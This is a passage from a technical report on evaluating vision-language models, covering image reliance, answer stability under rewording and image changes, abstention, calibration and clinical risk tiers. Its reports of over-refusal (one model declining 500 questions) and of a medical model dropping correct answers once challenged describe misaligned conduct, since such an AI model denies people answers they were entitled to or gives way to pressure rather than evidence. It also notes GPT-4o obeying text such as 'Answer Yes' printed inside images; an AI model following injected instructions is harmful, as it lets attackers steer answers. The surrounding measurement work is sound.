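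The baseline is weaker evidence about the model, because it shows that the model could have answered without the image, but not that it ignored the image when it had one. A radiologist could also guess well from the questions alone and still read the films when they are available.

There is still reason to suspect that models take the shortcut. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that, under the usual training objective, the gap between the best model that ignores images and the best model overall is exactly the information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. This is at most one bit per question when "yes" and "no" are equally common, but at most 0.29 bits when 95% of the answers to a question are "yes", so training then gives the model much less incentive to use the image. Across the ten kinds of image they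 used, from X-rays to documents, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points.

#### The newest models

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, ran 28 models with and without images on 1,116 questions about laboratory data. They had already removed or revised the questions they found answerable from the text alone. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model, when run without the image, reported that the image was missing and gave no answer.

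| | With images | Without images | Says the image is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

Every model did worse without images, by 14.5 points on average. Intern-S1 Pro, a model specialised in science, lost less than a point, so its score with images is almost no evidence that it can read laboratory data. Claude Opus 5.5's results are hard to interpret because it refused 500 of the questions with images, and each refusal counted as an error.

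Counting refusals as errors misleadingly makes GPT-6 Astra appear more dependent on the images than Gemini 4 Argon. Without the images, Astra declined nearly half the questions. It answered about 38% of the rest correctly, a higher rate than Argon's. A low score without images can therefore mean either that the text doesn't give away the answers or that the model declined to answer because the image was missing. Testers should report the number of refusals so that readers can tell which.

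### Rewording the question and nudging the image

The flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer. Evaluators can measure it without an answer key, and it can be high even when accuracy looks acceptable. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that a medical model correctly answered 78.7% of questions about chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, but had a flip rate of 74%.

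Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) applied the same idea to images in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, making 27 altered versions of each picture. They shifted it sideways by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped the edges, shrank it slightly, rotated it by 30 degrees or printed short text over it. Moving one picture of butterflies two pixels to the left changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from "yes" to "no". The next table gives the share of *NaturalBench* pictures for which at least one alteration of each kind changed the answer.

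| | Shift | Rotation | Added text | Any of the 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| InternVL | 14% | 21% | 12% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 17% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24% | 30% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 16% | 41% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 15% | 92% | 93% |

GPT-4o's 93% comes almost entirely from text added to the images, including phrases such as "Answer 'Yes'". That tests whether the model obeys instructions inside a picture, which matters for security, but it isn't a harmless change like a shift. GPT-4o's 19% for shifts is a much better indication of what happens when someone holds the phone slightly differently. Rotation can also change the correct answer if the question is about direction.

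Rewording had a similar effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues had a language model write ten new versions of each question, and about a third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers changed at least once. The model's overall accuracy was 79%. On the 43% of questions where no rewording, translation or image change altered its answer, its accuracy was 91%.

These models date from 2023 to 2025. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) finds the same problem in two other open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Radiologists routinely adjust a medical image's window level, which sets its brightness and contrast. Changing this setting altered 58% and 51% of the models' answers. On images from robots, changing the exposure altered 19% and 26%. The medical figures rest on about 200 cases each, and the paper uses a separate protocol to compare models, so these percentages don't show which of the two is more consistent.

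#### Making flip rates comparable

The flip rate, meaning the share of questions where at least one variant changes the answer, rises with the number of variants tried. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, five rewordings would give a flip rate of 23% and ten would give 40%. In practice, changes cluster on certain questions. A single alteration changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer 7% of the time. If the 27 alterations had acted independently, at least one would have changed the answer for 86% of the pictures, but the actual figure was 36%. We therefore can't calculate the flip rate for ten rewordings from the rate for five, so a requirement has to state the number of rewordings.

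The tester should also ask the same question about the same image more than once. In the driving test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its answer on 2% of these repeats and Kimi K3 on 79%. Kimi K3 gave the same answer for the real road and a blank picture only 23% of the time, but this isn't evidence of strong dependence on the image, because its answers matched only 21% of the time when the picture hadn't changed.

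Someone must check that each rewording keeps the question's meaning. After consistency training, the model in *Predictive Entropy* still changed its answer on 114 of 861 questions when they were reworded, but only ten of those changes came from rewordings that had changed the question's meaning. Such faulty rewordings could cause a larger share of the changes in a set that a language model wrote and nobody reviewed.

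A user may also challenge an answer instead of rewording the question. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested this with a medical model on 60 questions, using either the real image or a blank one. The model got four questions right only with the real image, and it gave up all four correct answers at the first challenge. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a reason not to treat firmness under pressure as evidence that the model used the image.

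### Sorting answers by stability and use of the image

Sadanandan and Behzadan combine the two reruns and sort every answer into one of four groups.

| | Changes when the image is removed | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every rewording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| At least one rewording changes it | Fragile | Worst |

The radiology model LLaVA-Rad Base had a flip rate of only 1.5% on PadChest, but 721 of its 732 answers (98.5%) were in the "Dangerous" group and none were in the "Ideal" group. Judged by flip rate alone, it would have ranked best of the five models tested. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with more than 50% of its answers in the "Dangerous" group.

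That threshold doesn't work, because a perfect model could exceed it. Without the image, a perfect model can only guess, and its answer stays the same whenever the guess is right. On balanced yes/no questions, a fixed guess is right half the time, so half of the model's answers would be "Dangerous". On PadChest, where 81% of the true answers are "yes", a perfect model that always guesses "yes" without the image would have 81% of its answers in that group. In general, a perfect model's "Dangerous" share equals its accuracy without images. The name "Dangerous" suggests much more than Sadanandan and Behzadan claim for their measure, which they describe as an upper bound on reliance on text.

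Counting how many answers the image corrected and how many it made wrong is more informative. If removing the image changes the answer to a yes/no question, exactly one of the two answers is right. We can therefore work out the counts for PadChest from the accuracy that Sadanandan and Behzadan report for each group, assuming every reply was a yes or a no. The first row shows a hypothetical perfect model that guesses "yes".

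| | Right without images | Corrected by the image | Spoiled by the image | Right with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 697 of 861 | 164 | 0 | 861 |
| LLaVA-Rad Base | 600 of 732 | 5 | 0 | 605 |
| MedGemma | 844 of 861 | 6 | 486 | 364 |
| MedGemma after consistency training | 846 of 861 | 7 | 236 | 617 |

The criticism of LLaVA-Rad Base still holds. The model answered 132 questions incorrectly without the images, and it corrected only five of those answers when given the images. This is much stronger evidence than the 98.5%, because a perfect model would have corrected all 132.

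MedGemma answered 98% of the questions correctly without images but only 42% with them, so the wording of these questions must be almost enough to answer them. If a model had answered every question correctly with the images and given MedGemma's answers without them, 98% of its answers would have been in the "Dangerous" group, about the same as for LLaVA-Rad Base. The "Ideal" label is also misleading, since only five of MedGemma's 80 "Ideal" answers were correct. Consistency training raised MedGemma's accuracy with images to 72%, mainly because adding the images made fewer of its correct answers wrong.

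The second set of X-rays, from the American collection MIMIC-CXR, has about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. LLaVA-Rad Base gave the same answer with and without the image on 62 of 78 questions, or 79%. A model that was always right with the image and always made the same guess without it would be expected to do so on only 50%. The sample is small, but the result is similar to the one from PadChest.

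Sadanandan and Behzadan also argue that consistency training makes models rely less on images. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, they found a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the "Dangerous" share. Part of this correlation arises because only consistent answers can count as "Dangerous", so a lower flip rate leaves room for a larger "Dangerous" group. On the balanced X-rays, MedGemma's "Dangerous" share rose from 26% to 58% with light training and to 79% with heavier training. The share of all answers that stayed the same without the image, consistent or not, rose less, from 55% to 65% to 81%.

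They checked their sorting by replacing each X-ray with five others chosen at random. "Dangerous" answers stayed the same in 78% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and "Ideal" answers in 26% to 77%. However, the true answer for a random replacement is often the same as for the original, so a model that reads both X-rays correctly may give the same answer for both.

### Swapping in an image with the opposite answer

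The solution is to choose a replacement image for which the correct answer is known to be the opposite. If the original film shows a pneumothorax, the replacement must not, and the question stays the same. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it gets one of each pair wrong, as with *NaturalBench*'s paired photographs. The swap avoids the difficulty with the four groups because a model that is always right changes its answer every time.

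The next table shows what this would look like for three models that Kale and Bajwa tested on pneumothorax, using the recall and false-alarm rates given earlier. This assumes that the tester randomly pairs films that show a pneumothorax with films that don't.

| | Single answers right | Both right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 81% | 65% | 32% |
| MedGemma | 71% | 45% | 53% |
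| Qwen2.5-VL | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |

In the remaining pairs, both answers are wrong. With random pairs, the share with both answers right equals recall times specificity, so the swap adds nothing to a test that already reports both rates for each question wording. If a model says "yes" to the same question equally often for films with and without the finding, its answers don't depend on whether the finding is present. A tester can check this without new runs if the results for each finding are kept separate.

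The swap is worth the effort when the images are carefully matched. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* uses CLIP to find a replacement that looks similar but has a different true answer. A hospital can match films by scanner and position, as well as by patient and chest drain. A model that does well on random pairs but poorly on matched ones may be relying on one of these features instead of the finding.

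Replacement images can make replies hard to judge. Ahmed and colleagues used wrong images of the same kind as the original to test whether models would notice that the image didn't show what the question asked about. Two reviewers disagreed on 46 of 140 sampled replies to these images, but on only 13 of 140 replies to blank ones. If a replacement is meant to reverse the correct answer, a radiologist should confirm the finding on both films before any model is tested on them.

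Evaluators can also keep the image and change what the question asks. In *PARC*, Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with rewordings and image changes that should leave the answer the same, and with others that should reverse it. For example, they asked which of two animals shown side by side has longer fur, then asked which has shorter fur, then swapped the two pictures. The models had the most trouble with changes in meaning, such as negations.

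## Testing whether the model declines to answer when it should

A user who asks a vision-language model a question sees only one answer and can't tell whether different wording would have changed it. The model can still protect the user by declining questions it would probably get wrong. Testing this requires separate measures, because F1 must either exclude refusals or count them as some other answer.

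### Two reasons to decline

A model should decline to answer when the image doesn't contain enough information and when the model is likely to be wrong, but these two cases need different tests. For example, no one can rule out a pneumothorax from an X-ray that cuts off the top of the lungs. Another X-ray may show a small pneumothorax that any radiologist would find but that a particular model usually misses. People can label unanswerable images once and use the labels to test every model, but the answerable questions a model is likely to get wrong have to be identified separately for each model.

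*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested both unanswerable images and likely errors. For unanswerable images, it used VizWiz, a collection of blind people's photographs and questions with labels for the unanswerable ones. For likely errors, it used photographs of dishes. Its rule was that a model should decline a photograph if the correct dish wasn't its first choice and it also failed in all ten separate attempts. This rule is too lenient for high-risk questions because it requires a model to answer even if only one of those ten attempts was right.

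The tester can vary how many questions the model declines and measure how often the remaining answers are wrong. This is usually better than labeling likely errors.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a model that can decline:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Most systems give each answer a confidence score and withhold answers that score below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the scores are informative, because the withheld answers are then wrong more often than the rest. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve.

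Ortiz measured this curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, using the confidence that the model stated with each answer.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Selective risk | Answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 296 |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 292 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 191 |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 189 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 52 |

Declining about a third of the questions cut the error rate by more than half. If the model's confidence had been uninformative, the error rate would have stayed near 23.6% at every cut-off. The steps in coverage are uneven because the confidence is mostly one of a few round values, such as 0.7 and 0.9, so a tester can choose only certain coverage levels. The 1.9% in the last row is one wrong answer out of 52, and the true rate could easily be as high as 9%.

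The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. Whitehead and colleagues applied it to visual question answering in 2022 and found that accurate models were surprisingly bad at declining when they should. They tested four models on everyday photographs and measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four, was right on 70% of the questions but could answer only 6.8% of them at a selective risk of 1%. None of the other three reached 7.5%. ViLBERT was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than CLIP-ViL but had slightly higher coverage at that risk, so a buyer can't tell from accuracy which model is better at declining.

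Whitehead and colleagues then trained a selector, a small separate network that uses the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer to predict whether the answer is right. This raised CLIP-ViL's coverage from 6.8% to 15.6% at the same 1% risk. A perfect selector would have raised it to 65.7%. With a selector that received only the question or only the image, the model could answer almost nothing at that risk.

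Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. CLIP-ViL's selector more than doubled coverage at 1% risk but reduced the area only from 10.8% to 10.2%. Most of the area comes from error rates that are too high for high-risk questions, so coverage at the required risk limit is a much more useful measure.

### Finding a better confidence signal

One possible signal of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the words of its answer. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) lists others, including asking the model to rate its confidence, asking it whether its own answer is true, and measuring how much several answers to the same question disagree. A buyer may be unable to use word probabilities, since suppliers of the leading models often don't provide them. Disagreement can be measured for any model, but five answers cost about five times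 as much as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time looks confident.

*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) evaluates an answer using the parts of the image that the model examined. The answering model zooms in and returns the crops with its answer. A smaller model then scores whether the answer is right, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image, and whether they support the answer. The smaller model needs only the crops, reasoning and answer, so Rodriguez and Rohrbach could train it on one open model and use it unchanged on OpenAI's o3 and Gemini-3-Pro.

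The next table compares SIEVES with a same-sized selector trained only to predict whether the answer is right. HR-Bench-8k contains high-resolution photographs, and AdVQA contains questions that people wrote to make a model fail.

| Questions and allowed selective risk | Model | Accuracy without declining | Coverage, ordinary selector | Coverage, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR-Bench-8k, 1% | o3 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
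| HR-Bench-8k, 1% | Gemini-3-Pro | 90.1% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| AdVQA, 10% | o3 | 72.4% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| AdVQA, 10% | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.4% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| VizWiz, 20% | o3 | 46.9% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| VizWiz, 20% | Gemini-3-Pro | 43.6% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

SIEVES is better in every row, but its coverage is still low. The VizWiz results matter most for the woman with two medicine bottles, because blind people took those photographs and asked those questions. Even if she accepted one wrong answer in five, o3 could answer only about one question in nine. Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose the lowest risk level at which any method reached 10% coverage, so on VizWiz no method reached 10% coverage at 15% risk. Newer models may do better.

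### Effective Reliability

It is hard to compare two models when one has higher coverage and the other has lower selective risk. Whitehead and colleagues therefore proposed a single score, Effective Reliability. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, where c is a penalty that the tester chooses. The score is the average over all questions:

Effective Reliability = (right answers − c × wrong answers) / all questions

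(Their version also gives partial credit for answers that only some of the human annotators gave.)

Suppose a tester asks each of two models 1,000 questions. A bold model gets 855 right and 45 wrong and declines 100, so its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 5%. A cautious model gets 597 right and 3 wrong and declines 400, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 0.5%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Bold model | Cautious model |
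|---|---|---|
| 1 | (855 − 45) / 1,000 = 0.810 | (597 − 3) / 1,000 = 0.594 |
| 10 | (855 − 450) / 1,000 = 0.405 | (597 − 30) / 1,000 = 0.567 |
| 100 | (855 − 4,500) / 1,000 = −3.645 | (597 − 300) / 1,000 = 0.297 |

The two models score the same at a penalty of about 6.1. At penalties above 19, the bold model scores below 0, which is the score of a model that declines every question.

The penalty also determines the best cut-off. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when

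p > c / (1 + c)

The model should therefore answer only if it is at least 50% sure at a penalty of 1, 91% sure at 10 and 99% sure at 100. Whitehead and colleagues chose a cut-off for each penalty using questions separate from the test questions. As the penalty rose, CLIP-ViL with its selector answered 79%, 40% and 11% of the test questions and scored 0.555, 0.259 and 0.080. Without the option to decline, the same model scored 0.477, −1.533 and −21.628.

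High penalties make the score very sensitive to errors in the answer key. If one of the cautious model's three errors is really a labeling mistake, its score at a penalty of 100 rises from 0.297 to 0.398. Whitehead and colleagues checked the wrong answers by hand at that penalty and found that most really were wrong and that correcting the rest didn't change the ranking. On a set of 1,000 questions, a tester should always check the wrong answers by hand too.

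### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 65 are right. The differences are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 7.5 points.

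Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will decline the right questions. A model that is right 76% of the time and states 76% confidence for every answer has no calibration error, but no cut-off can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Another model that states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two values would remove all its errors. Calibration matters when someone uses the stated confidence directly, for example in the formula p > c / (1 + c). If the tester chooses the cut-off from measured error rates, only the order of the confidences matters.

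Calibration can also break down when the evidence gets worse. When Ortiz removed two thirds of the video frames, the model's median confidence didn't change, and he concludes that the model can't detect when it is unable to answer. His other figures support that conclusion less strongly. The average stated confidence fell only slightly, from 0.832 to 0.804, but the error rate without a cut-off also rose only slightly, from 23.6% to 27.4%. At the cut-off of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% and selective risk stayed at about 9%, which is how a useful cut-off should behave.

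His example of overconfidence also fits this interpretation. With fewer frames, the model wrongly answered a question about two dogs but lowered its confidence from 1.00 to 0.70, so the answer would have been withheld under the cut-off. The confidence Ortiz calculated from word probabilities is more worrying. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but this confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

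### Images that can't settle the question

A model may decline its own likely errors and still answer questions that nobody could answer from the image. Testing this requires unanswerable images and comparable answerable ones, and the tester has to count refusals on both. As with yes/no answers, precision and recall are useful:

- The precision of refusals is the share of the model's refusals that were justified.
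- The recall of refusals is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined.

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a test from computer-generated rooms. They placed one piece of furniture in front of another and asked about the position, distance or size of the one behind. If less than 5% of it was visible, the correct reply was "Cannot determine". They kept questions about partly hidden objects only if human reviewers could answer them. In all, 22% of the questions were unanswerable.

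| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Precision of refusals | Recall of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 63.3% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 41.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 62.9% | 8.4% |

None of the eight models exceeded 55% on both precision and recall. GPT-5-mini had the highest precision and the best accuracy on answerable questions, but it answered more than nine in ten of the questions it should have declined. GPT-4o declined the most unanswerable questions and would have ranked first on a test with only unanswerable images, but more than half of its refusals were unjustified.

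#### Telling the model to decline

The easiest way to get a model to decline is to tell it to abstain when uncertain. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that this instruction made models nearly perfectly robust in several tests with ordinary photographs. It didn't work for classifying galaxies by shape, which they attribute to the models' lack of specialist knowledge. Models may also lack the specialist knowledge needed to interpret X-rays, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the instruction will be enough.

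The standard prompt in the hidden-furniture test already allowed the model to decline. A second prompt told it to check first whether it could see enough and whether the viewpoint might mislead it. With the second prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 30.4% of the unanswerable questions instead of 8.4%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Per 1,000 questions with the same mix of answerable and unanswerable ones, that is about 48 more justified refusals and 90 fewer correct answers. Whether the second prompt is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and on how many of the 90 became refusals instead of errors.

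Further training worked better. It raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 69.3% to 94.7%, and the model's accuracy on answerable questions from 53.1% to 74.6%. The test scenes were new but similar to the training scenes, so these results don't show that the model would decline to answer a question about a blurred photograph of a medicine label.

Changes meant to reduce hallucinations can also remove refusals. Visual contrastive decoding, one such method, runs the model on the real image and on a distorted copy, and favours words that the real image makes more likely. *Lost in Contrast* reports that nine models using it declined only 3 times in 21,816 answers about dishes. Adding an instruction to decline didn't fully solve this. The model often responded to the instruction more strongly when it saw the distorted copy, so the comparison cancelled the instruction's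 effect. When the researchers gave the instruction only with the real image, one model declined to answer for about three quarters of all the photographs. A tester should therefore repeat the refusal tests whenever a supplier changes how the model generates its answers, even if the model itself is unchanged.

Testers should report results separately for each reason a model should decline. Hasanov and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to make it decline more readily. This worked best when the question didn't fit the image or the answer options didn't fit the question. When the options lacked the correct answer, having the model decline when its confidence was low remained competitive. For X-rays, a tester could give separate results for underexposed films, films that cut off part of the lungs, and films of the wrong body part.

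### Medical images that the model shouldn't interpret

Before looking for disease, a radiologist checks that the image shows the right body part and is the right way up, and that nothing has gone wrong with the file. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Each of its 1,880 tasks shows four or nine medical images in a grid. In 1,175 tasks, one image doesn't belong, for example because it is upside down or shows a different part of the body. In the other 705, nothing is wrong, and the model has to recognise that.

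| | One image doesn't belong | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 89.4% | 95.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best average score of the 17 models, 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for the human experts. Many models did much worse on grids where nothing was wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on only 2.9% of those grids, so a hospital that used it to check incoming images would get constant false alarms.

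The question format also had a large effect. MedGemma scored 86.1% when it named the position of the odd image in its own words, and 23.6% when it chose the position from a list. A hospital should test the format that its software will use.

Khan and colleagues tested mostly small or older models, and finding the odd image in a grid differs from refusing to interpret a single unsuitable image. A model might recognise an ankle X-ray among chest X-rays but still give a diagnosis when asked whether the ankle X-ray shows a pneumothorax. The tester should ask that question with the ankle X-ray and again with no image, since models often describe images they never received.

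### A statistical limit on wrong answers

A cut-off that gives a selective risk of 4% on the test questions may give a higher risk in use, partly because of chance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe a way to choose a cut-off that accounts for this. They tested it on text-only models, but it needs only a confidence score for each answer and a label marking the answer right or wrong, so it also works for VLMs.

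1. Set the highest acceptable selective risk, such as 5%, and the acceptable chance that the method fails, such as 5%.
2. List the candidate cut-offs before seeing any results.
3. Run the model on a separate set of labelled questions, called the calibration set.
4. For each candidate, count the answers the model would give and how many of them are wrong.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk for each candidate, dividing the acceptable chance of failure by the number of candidates.
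6. Choose the cut-off that allows the most answers while keeping the upper bound within the limit. If there isn't one, report that the model can't meet the limit.

The division in the fifth step is necessary because the more cut-offs a tester tries, the more likely one is to look good by chance. Dong and Shinnou's proof requires this division, and testers should follow the proof rather than the printed algorithm, which omits the division and takes the candidate cut-offs from the calibration results.

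They offer two formulas for the upper bound. The simpler one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

upper bound = wrong answers / n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of answers given and δ is the chance of failure allowed for that candidate. The other, the Clopper–Pearson bound, comes from the exact probabilities of getting so few errors. It needs statistical software but far fewer questions, as the next table shows. The figures are the number of answers needed, all of them correct, for 95% confidence.

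| Limit on selective risk | Formula | One cut-off | Ten candidate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Clopper–Pearson | 59 | 104 |
| 5% | Hoeffding | 600 | 1,060 |
| 1% | Clopper–Pearson | 299 | 528 |
| 1% | Hoeffding | 14,979 | 26,492 |

These counts include only questions the model answers, so if it answers one in seven, getting 528 answers takes about 3,700 labelled questions. By the same calculation, Ortiz's 9.4% error rate (18 errors in 191 answers) has an upper bound of about 14%, or about 17% after allowing for the 25 cut-offs he tried.

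#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that future cases and the calibration set are exchangeable, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong on 2% of its answers about films from the X-ray room and 10% of its answers about films from portable machines. If portable films make up 10% of the answers, the selective risk is 2.8%. If the hospital later buys more portable machines and the share of portable films rises to 60%, the risk becomes 6.8%, above a 5% limit, even though the model and the cut-off haven't changed. A new version of the model would also invalidate the guarantee.

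Reusing a cut-off on new kinds of questions can also make a model too cautious. Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose a cut-off on one set of questions, with a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, and applied it unchanged to five others. On HR-Bench-8k, o3 with SIEVES had an Effective Reliability of about 0.18. If o3 had answered every question, at the 82% accuracy reported for that set, it would have scored 0.46 (0.82 − 2 × 0.18).

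Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all the answers given. If 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a model that confidently answers "no" every time has a selective risk of 2%, so it meets a 5% limit even though it misses every case. For high-risk questions, the tester should also set a limit for each kind of error, such as wrong "no" answers on films that do show a pneumothorax.

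### The cost of declining too often

Effective Reliability treats a refusal as costing nothing, although refusals take up the time of the woman with two medicine bottles and of the radiologist. The score can include this by subtracting d points for each refusal. The model should then answer when

p > (c − d) / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, deducting 1 point for each refusal lowers the confidence a model needs to justify answering from 91% to 82%. It can also change which model is better. With the same penalty for wrong answers and none for refusals, the cautious model scored 0.567 and the bold one 0.405, but the cautious model declined four times as many questions. The bold model scores higher once the deduction for each refusal exceeds 0.54 points.

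People can often agree more easily on a minimum coverage, the share of questions the model must answer, than on how to weigh wrong answers against declined ones. In the X-ray queue described earlier, the hospital sends declined films to the front and allows at most 10% of films without a pneumothorax to go there. A model that declines 15% of the films without a pneumothorax fails, even if it never gives a wrong answer. For the patient at home, a model that declines half the time may be acceptable as long as every refusal includes advice to get medical help.

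How much a refusal inconveniences the user also depends on what the model says. If it asks for a photograph of the other side of the bottle, the woman may lose only a few seconds. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* tested a similar ability with pairs of objects photographed from a misleading angle. When asked to pick the most useful of five views, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time. When it first had to decide whether it needed another view, it succeeded in only 28.5% of cases, either by answering correctly or by declining and choosing the right view. A tester can measure whether the model's requests are useful by giving it an unclear photograph, following its instructions, and checking whether it answers correctly the second time.

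## Weighing severity and subgroups, and reaching a decision

Suppose two models answer the same 400 questions about head scans. Half the questions ask whether the image is a CT scan, and half ask whether it shows bleeding in the brain. In each half, the correct answer is "yes" for 100 questions. One model fails to recognise ten CT scans, the other misses ten bleeds, and neither makes any other mistake. Both models have 190 true positives and ten false negatives, which gives each an F1 of 0.97.

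A missed bleed can kill a patient, while a mistake about the type of scan is unlikely to hurt anyone because the hospital knows which machine made the image. Both models made only misses, so giving misses more weight than false alarms doesn't separate them, and the weight has to depend on the question instead.

### Risk tiers

Clinicians can supply that weight by sorting the questions into risk tiers according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five tiers for a test built on 300 medical cases.

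| Tier | Questions | Weight | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Type of image and similar, with no clinical harm from a wrong answer | 1 | 71 |
| L2 | Location, with no effect on treatment | 2 | 31 |
| L3 | Presence of a finding, where a miss delays care | 3 | 118 |
| L4 | Serious disease, where a miss leads to the wrong treatment | 5 | 43 |
| L5 | Findings that need urgent action | 8 | 37 |

Two radiologists assigned the tiers separately. Their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they disagreed mostly about whether a question belonged in L2 or L3.

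The severity of an error can depend on why the doctor ordered the scan. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) grades errors in radiology reports as critical, urgent, notable or routine, based on guidance from the American College of Radiology. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the doctor ordered the scan to look for a blood clot in the lung, but a routine one if the statement answers no clinical question.

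A rule based only on a finding's name can't make this distinction. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, describes one that rated 550 of 551 false alarms as minor and none as severe. Test builders can also misjudge severity. Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors into CT reports. All the errors were meant to be clinically significant, but radiologists rated only 29% of those they found as significant.

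Like the pass mark, the tiers have to be in writing before anyone runs the model.

### How MedVIGIL works

Four radiologists worked on MedVIGIL. Two labelled every case independently, then worked together to write the variants of each case's question. A third, senior radiologist settled their disagreements and approved the final version. The fourth, from another institution, took no part in building the test and answered the finished questions to provide a human score.

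The variants bring the total to 2,556 multiple-choice questions, or probes, each with five options. Some are traps with a false premise. For example, one X-ray shows a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, and the trap asks how large the left-sided pneumothorax is. The correct answer is that the premise is wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose it, while GPT-4o chose an answer based on there being a left-sided pneumothorax.

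Jiang and colleagues call GPT-4o's error a silent failure. The model gave an ordinary answer when the only correct response was to refuse or to correct the question, so a user would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The test has seven metrics:

- accuracy on the original questions
- accuracy on reworded questions
- accuracy on negated questions, which have the opposite answer
- accuracy after removing a detail that doesn't affect the answer
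- accuracy on related questions that need no image
- the silent-failure rate on the traps
- the visual contrast, which is accuracy when only the relevant part of the image is visible minus accuracy when that part is hidden and the model should refuse.

There are also 240 counterfactual triplets. Each combines the original question, a rewording with the same answer, and a version with an added hypothetical condition that changes the answer. A model has to get all three right. Jiang and colleagues released the triplets but haven't reported scores for them.

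They combine six of the seven metrics into a composite score:

capability = average of the first four accuracies

safety = 100 − weighted silent-failure rate

grounding = (visual contrast + 50 + accuracy with the relevant part hidden) / 2

composite = 3 / (1/capability + 1/safety + 1/grounding)

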